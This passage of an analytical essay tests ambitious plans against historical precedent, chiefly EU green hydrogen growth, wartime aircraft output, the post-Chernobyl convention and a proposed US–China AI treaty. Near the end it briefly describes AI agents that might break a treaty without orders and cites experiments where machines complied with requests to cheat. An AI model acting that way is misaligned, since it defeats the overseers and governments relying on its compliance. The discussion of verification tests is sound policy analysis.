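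The chance of success is therefore 49% if governments mount an emergency effort and 0.2% if they don't, so an overall estimate also requires the probability, q, that they will. The overall chance is then 49% × q + 0.2% × (1 − q). If q is 10%, that is about 5%.

### What happened to the hydrogen plans

In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, Odenweller and Ueckerdt followed 190 hydrogen projects worldwide that were due to start in 2023. By 2021, developers had announced 4.3 GW for 2023, but they finished only 0.3 GW (7%) on time. The figure for 2022 was 6%. Kazlou and colleagues' 88% failure rate for carbon capture is a different measure because it counts plants that developers never built. Most of the late hydrogen projects could still open, though 14% of the capacity announced by 2021 had disappeared from the database.

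Odenweller and Ueckerdt blame higher costs, a lack of committed buyers, and slow subsidies and rules. None of the projects announced in 2021 or 2022 without a final investment decision opened on time in 2023. About 97% of the 422 GW announced for 2030 still had no final investment decision.

In Europe, even the simulations' starting point was too high. Agence Europe's *Growth in European hydrogen market "well below" European and national targets* reports that ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, counted 0.308 GW in 2024, up 51% in a year. That implies about 0.2 GW in 2023, below the lowest value in the simulations (0.26 GW), although the two counts may not cover exactly the same plants. Capacity reached 0.49 GW at the end of 2025 and about 0.51 GW in September 2026, according to IWR's *EU-Wasserstoffmarkt* (2026).

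Growth in 2024 and 2025 was close to the average for wind and solar, but from a much smaller base, and then it almost stopped. *EU's Hydrogen Production Capacity Falls Short of 2030 Goals, Warns ACER* (Martin, 2026) reports that ACER now compares capacity with 2030 targets of 30 to 58 GW. Reaching 30 GW by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 160% a year, and reaching 100 GW nearly 250%. At 126% a year, Europe would reach 30 GW in autumn 2031 and 100 GW in early 2033. An emergency effort that began today would probably miss all these targets.

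Projects that are operating, under construction or past a final investment decision total 4.2 GW. Finishing them all by 2030 would require growth of about 64% a year, similar to wind and solar in their better years, and would reach a seventh of the lowest target.

The world as a whole has done better. IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026) reports that capacity doubled in 2025 to more than 4 GW, mainly because of several large projects in China. Growth since 2021 has averaged about 60% a year, compared with a global average of 39% for wind and solar in the simulations. But the same review found that planned production for 2030 had fallen by 10 million tonnes in a year, to 27 million. Argus Media (2026) reports that the agency considers such corrections typical of emerging industries, and that investment in low-emissions hydrogen rose 80% in 2025, to $8 billion. The industry may well recover,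 but too late to meet the 2030 targets.

### What the emergencies had

American companies built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, doubling output every year on average. The European energy crisis was also an emergency, and the EU responded by raising its hydrogen target to two and a half times its previous level. Production did not rise to match, because the EU lacked most of what had made the wartime factories fast.

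| | American war production | Green hydrogen in the EU | A US–China cap on AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The government bought the output and paid for most new factories | Few buyers have committed | The governments would fund the inspectorate |
| Power to redirect resources | The government stopped civilian car production in 1942 | Mostly subsidies and quotas | Governments can order companies to admit inspectors |
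| Working design | Aircraft and cargo ships already existed | Electrolysers work, but most plants need custom engineering | Cameras and site visits exist, on-chip meters don't |
| Who must agree | One government | Producers, pipeline owners and customers, all at about the same time | At least two rival governments |

Odenweller and colleagues think hydrogen could grow at emergency rates if governments guaranteed revenue and coordinated producers, infrastructure and customers. That growth would also have to last. American aircraft production tripled in 1941 but grew by only about 12% in 1944, and hydrogen in Europe would need to grow faster than the wartime average for more than four years.

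An emergency would help an AI inspectorate more than the treaty behind it, since a frightened government can hire and train people on its own. But treaties can also move quickly after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. By 26 September governments had adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. It entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion, which was far faster than any of the nine treaties.

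This case shows how a small sample can miss a fast precedent, and also what made the speed possible. Negotiators could start from voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents that the IAEA had published in 1985. The convention only asked governments to share information, and it needed the consent of only three countries. A treaty that puts inspectors in data centres would have none of these advantages, but an agreement to report serious AI incidents could have them.

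### Will AI speed up governments?

Plans for AI could be carried out faster with help from AI itself, which no past treaty had. Two essays from 2025 take opposite views of how fast AI will change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take time to change. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work.

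In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress in a decade or less. They ask readers to imagine the last hundred years happening ten times as fast while people still think and organise at their usual speed. At that pace, the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

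Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse more about technology than about governments. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow institutions to hold AI back, while MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to advance faster than institutions can adapt. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI will help people make decisions, but they warn that some decisions will have to be made before that help is available. Neither essay argues that governments will speed up as much as technology might. For a precedent check, choosing between the two views mostly changes the deadline and has little effect on how long a treaty takes.

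Evidence from 2026 suggests that faster work on one task often leads to a queue at the next. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 British and American scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). The scientists estimated that AI saved them almost seven hours a week, but about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. Scientists' estimates of their own time savings may be off, and parliaments differ from software companies, though they probably have more steps that AI can't do.

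A simple formula shows how much this matters. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the remaining time is:

new duration = old duration × (1 − p + p/s)

In the worked example, the international agreement would take 74 months at typical speeds, but only 36 were available. The table applies the same p and s to every step.

| Share of each step that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
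|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 62 months | 52 | 49 |
| Half | 56 | 41 | 37 |
| Two thirds | 49 | 30 | 25 |

The plan meets its deadline only if AI can do about two thirds of the work many times faster. AI can clearly do drafting, translation and legal analysis. But better drafting would have done little to speed up the NPT or the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose delays were political.

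AI would help more if it removed a cause of disagreement. Governments often refuse inspections because inspectors might learn secrets. The law article *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments deploy AI agents that carry out instructions except where doing so would break a particular treaty. If that worked, other countries could rely on the agents' design for part of the assurance they now get from inspectors, and would need fewer inspections. An American–Soviet dispute over inspections delayed a nuclear test ban for years, so this could save a lot of time.

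The idea depends on several things that nobody has yet achieved. Engineers would have to make agents obey a treaty reliably in unfamiliar situations, where alignment training still often fails. Other governments would have to check that the agents follow the treaty and that the state isn't running different ones elsewhere. The article acknowledges that covering only some of a state's agents could leave a loophole. It mostly sets aside the use of AI to negotiate or draft treaties, so it doesn't estimate how much time that could save.

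AI could also make agreements harder. The article describes AI agents that are loyal to their government but indifferent to the law and might break a treaty without being ordered to. A government that meant to comply would struggle to prove it. The article also cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat more often than people did. Planners shouldn't shorten any duration on the expectation of treaty-following agents until someone demonstrates them under realistic conditions.

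### Testing the forecasts behind the deadlines

The deadlines deserve the same scrutiny as the plans. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will replace the best people in a whole field of research in 2027. No machine has done this before, so the forecast has no precedent either, and Davidson's base-rate method gave low odds of anything like it even by 2036. Anyone who rejects a fast treaty for lack of precedent needs a further reason to accept this forecast.

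The forecasters have a reason to expect unprecedented speed, which is that AI is speeding up AI research. Historical rates don't already fully account for this, because METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the effect has grown. The speed-up may not reach the slowest part of the work, since models did poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method. But AI's results in mathematics this year would have looked absurd to anyone extrapolating from the past. On balance, the forecast has better support than a pathway that needs a treaty in nine months, because someone has measured the mechanism behind it, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

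The forecast has also moved quickly. The group now gives roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before November 2026, even the member who expected this soonest gave only even odds of it happening before 2029. A treaty that takes effect in 2029 would be too late if AI reaches that level before 2028, but could matter a great deal if it doesn't. Planners can reasonably work on such a treaty in case AI arrives later, while preparing something smaller in case it arrives sooner.

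Part of the disagreement is about which event counts as the deadline, and historical rates can't settle that. MIRI's researchers fear a superintelligence inside a single laboratory, so for them the deadline is the moment somebody builds one. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI does most of its good and harm through widespread use, governments have more time.

### How verdicts affect effort

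The result of a precedent check can change what people do, and so whether the plan succeeds. Odenweller and colleagues worry that a pessimistic forecast could help keep hydrogen scarce. If investors expect scarcity, steelmakers won't convert their plants to use hydrogen, and producers won't find customers.

Optimism about feasibility can also do harm. Modellers put large amounts of carbon removal into climate scenarios, and critics complained that including it made it look feasible. Jewell and Cherp call this "performativity". They also describe a circle in which politicians set a temperature target, researchers build scenarios that meet it, and politicians then cite the scenarios as proof that the target is achievable. Researchers who work closely with politicians may find it awkward to ask whether those politicians control as much as the scenarios assume.

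The AI roadmaps face a similar risk because their authors also campaign for them and because vivid detail makes any plan more convincing. A separate team should run the check and publish its reference cases so that the roadmaps' supporters can challenge them.

Jewell and Cherp suggest marking the area beyond the reference cases as a zone of "unprecedented effort", which people are free to enter. This is better than calling a plan infeasible, because it describes the record and leaves the decision to the reader. But the label doesn't show how far beyond the record a plan goes, so the checker should also report the nearest precedent. For European hydrogen, the checker should report that the lowest target needs growth of 160% a year for four years, and that the nearest precedent, American aircraft production, averaged about 100%.

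A low chance of success is also not enough reason to give up. A plan with a 5% chance of success is worth trying if success would be worth more than 20 times everything given up to attempt it. Many people would say that preventing a catastrophe easily meets that condition. But what is given up includes whatever the planners neglect in the meantime, which can be the larger part. Odenweller and colleagues note that if hydrogen turns out to be plentiful, companies can always find more uses for it, but if it stays scarce, it may be too late to switch to something else.

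### Responses to a failed check

The simplest response is to start earlier. At typical speeds, the worked example's agreement would have had to begin in November 2023 to finish by the end of 2029, so it is too late to do this for the whole plan. But before any talks open, governments can still build registers, train inspectors and write incident-reporting guidelines, as the IAEA wrote such guidelines before Chernobyl. This work also prepares them for a crisis in which political support suddenly appears and may not last.

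Planners can also make the step smaller. The Dutch government cut its forecast for electrolyser capacity in 2030 from 3–4 GW to 1.2–1.5 GW, citing higher costs, network fees and uncertain demand (Bergenson, 2026, *Netherlands Lowers Green Hydrogen Electrolyser Capacity Forecast for 2030*). The lower figure is easier to reach, but it leaves less hydrogen for the rest of the pathway, and something else has to replace it. Planners therefore have to work back from the goal again. For example, an agreement between the United States and China to report AI incidents might be reached in months, but it would not stop anyone from training a superintelligence. It belongs in the pathway only if it makes a later, stricter agreement quicker or more likely.

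Another route may avoid the slow step. The IEA has lowered the amount of electrolysis in its net-zero scenario in each annual update for several years, partly because electric vehicles and electric heating progressed faster than hydrogen. *Can 'green hydrogen' grow fast enough for 1.5C?* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt, 2023) recommends expanding heat pumps, electric cars and electric trucks as a hedge, since these already work. The alternative has to pass the same check, which the national AI regulator in the worked example also failed at typical speeds.

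If planners keep the original step, they should name the mechanism that will make it faster than every past case. "Political will" doesn't explain the extra speed, because the reference cases had it too. Cheap, mass-produced electrolysers would be a suitable mechanism for hydrogen, and China's doubling of world capacity gives some support for it. This mechanism is limited because factories can mass-produce the core of an electrolyser, but engineers still have to design much of the surrounding plant for each site.

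Naming the mechanism that is meant to deliver an unprecedented speed also lets planners choose a date for giving up on it. The IEA estimates that more than 100 GW of announced electrolysers cannot be operating by 2030 unless developers make their investment decisions by the end of 2027. A government counting on those projects can track those decisions and move its money to heat pumps and electric trucks if they aren't made in time. For an AI treaty that relies on treaty-following agents, the equivalent would be a public test, with a deadline, in which a rival government's experts try to make the agents break the rules.
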